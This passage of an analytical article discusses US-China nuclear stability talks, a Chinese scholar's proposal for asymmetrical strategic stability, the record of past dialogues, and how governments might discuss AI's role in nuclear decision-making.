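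He proposed the goal of "asymmetrical strategic stability". The United States would assure China that it does not intend to undermine China's ability to retaliate, and China would assure the United States that it does not seek an equal number of weapons. Transparency would be only a means to this end.

The chapter also lists AI among the technologies that may complicate calculations of nuclear stability. Li says earlier dialogues often covered missile defence but gave the other technologies little or no attention. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general writing in the same volume, however, includes AI among the subjects discussed. Both could be right if the participants mentioned AI without examining it closely.

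Li argues for discussing these technologies because countries race to acquire them out of fear that a rival will do so first and pull further ahead. If being first brings little advantage, the race is unnecessary, and talks could help both sides find that out. Chinese experts disagree about whether AI would bring such an advantage. Several surveyed by Su and Yuan think it will not fundamentally change whether the major powers' nuclear weapons survive an attack, while others fear it will expose hidden launchers.

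The record of past talks is discouraging. Experts and officials from China and the United States met 22 times between 2004 and 2019, the officials in a private capacity. According to Roberts, the Pentagon agency that funded the meetings stopped doing so after Chinese participation declined and Americans grew frustrated that China would not agree to official talks. Lewis Dunn, a former American ambassador who attended many of the sessions, wrote that nearly two decades of dialogue had done too little to stop the slide towards confrontation. Li blamed the bad atmosphere partly on problems with US visas, sanctions on participating organisations and harassment of participants at the US border.

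China's side of his bargain has also become harder to believe, because its arsenal has more than doubled since he wrote. The arsenal is still far smaller than America's, but American officials have more reason to ask for numbers and not just assurances. Promises about AI would be even harder to check, because establishing what role software plays in a decision is harder than counting missiles.

The Tsinghua security centre and Brookings have held a dialogue on AI since 2019, and in May 2026 the Chinese and US governments agreed to hold their own AI talks. Li is not known to have taken part in either. The governments could start modestly by agreeing on what the Lima sentence covers, particularly whether "human control over the decision" extends to the warning assessment that leaders receive. Sun Chenghao's proposal to examine deployment and decision steps separately would help, and the governments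 could discuss it without showing each other any software.
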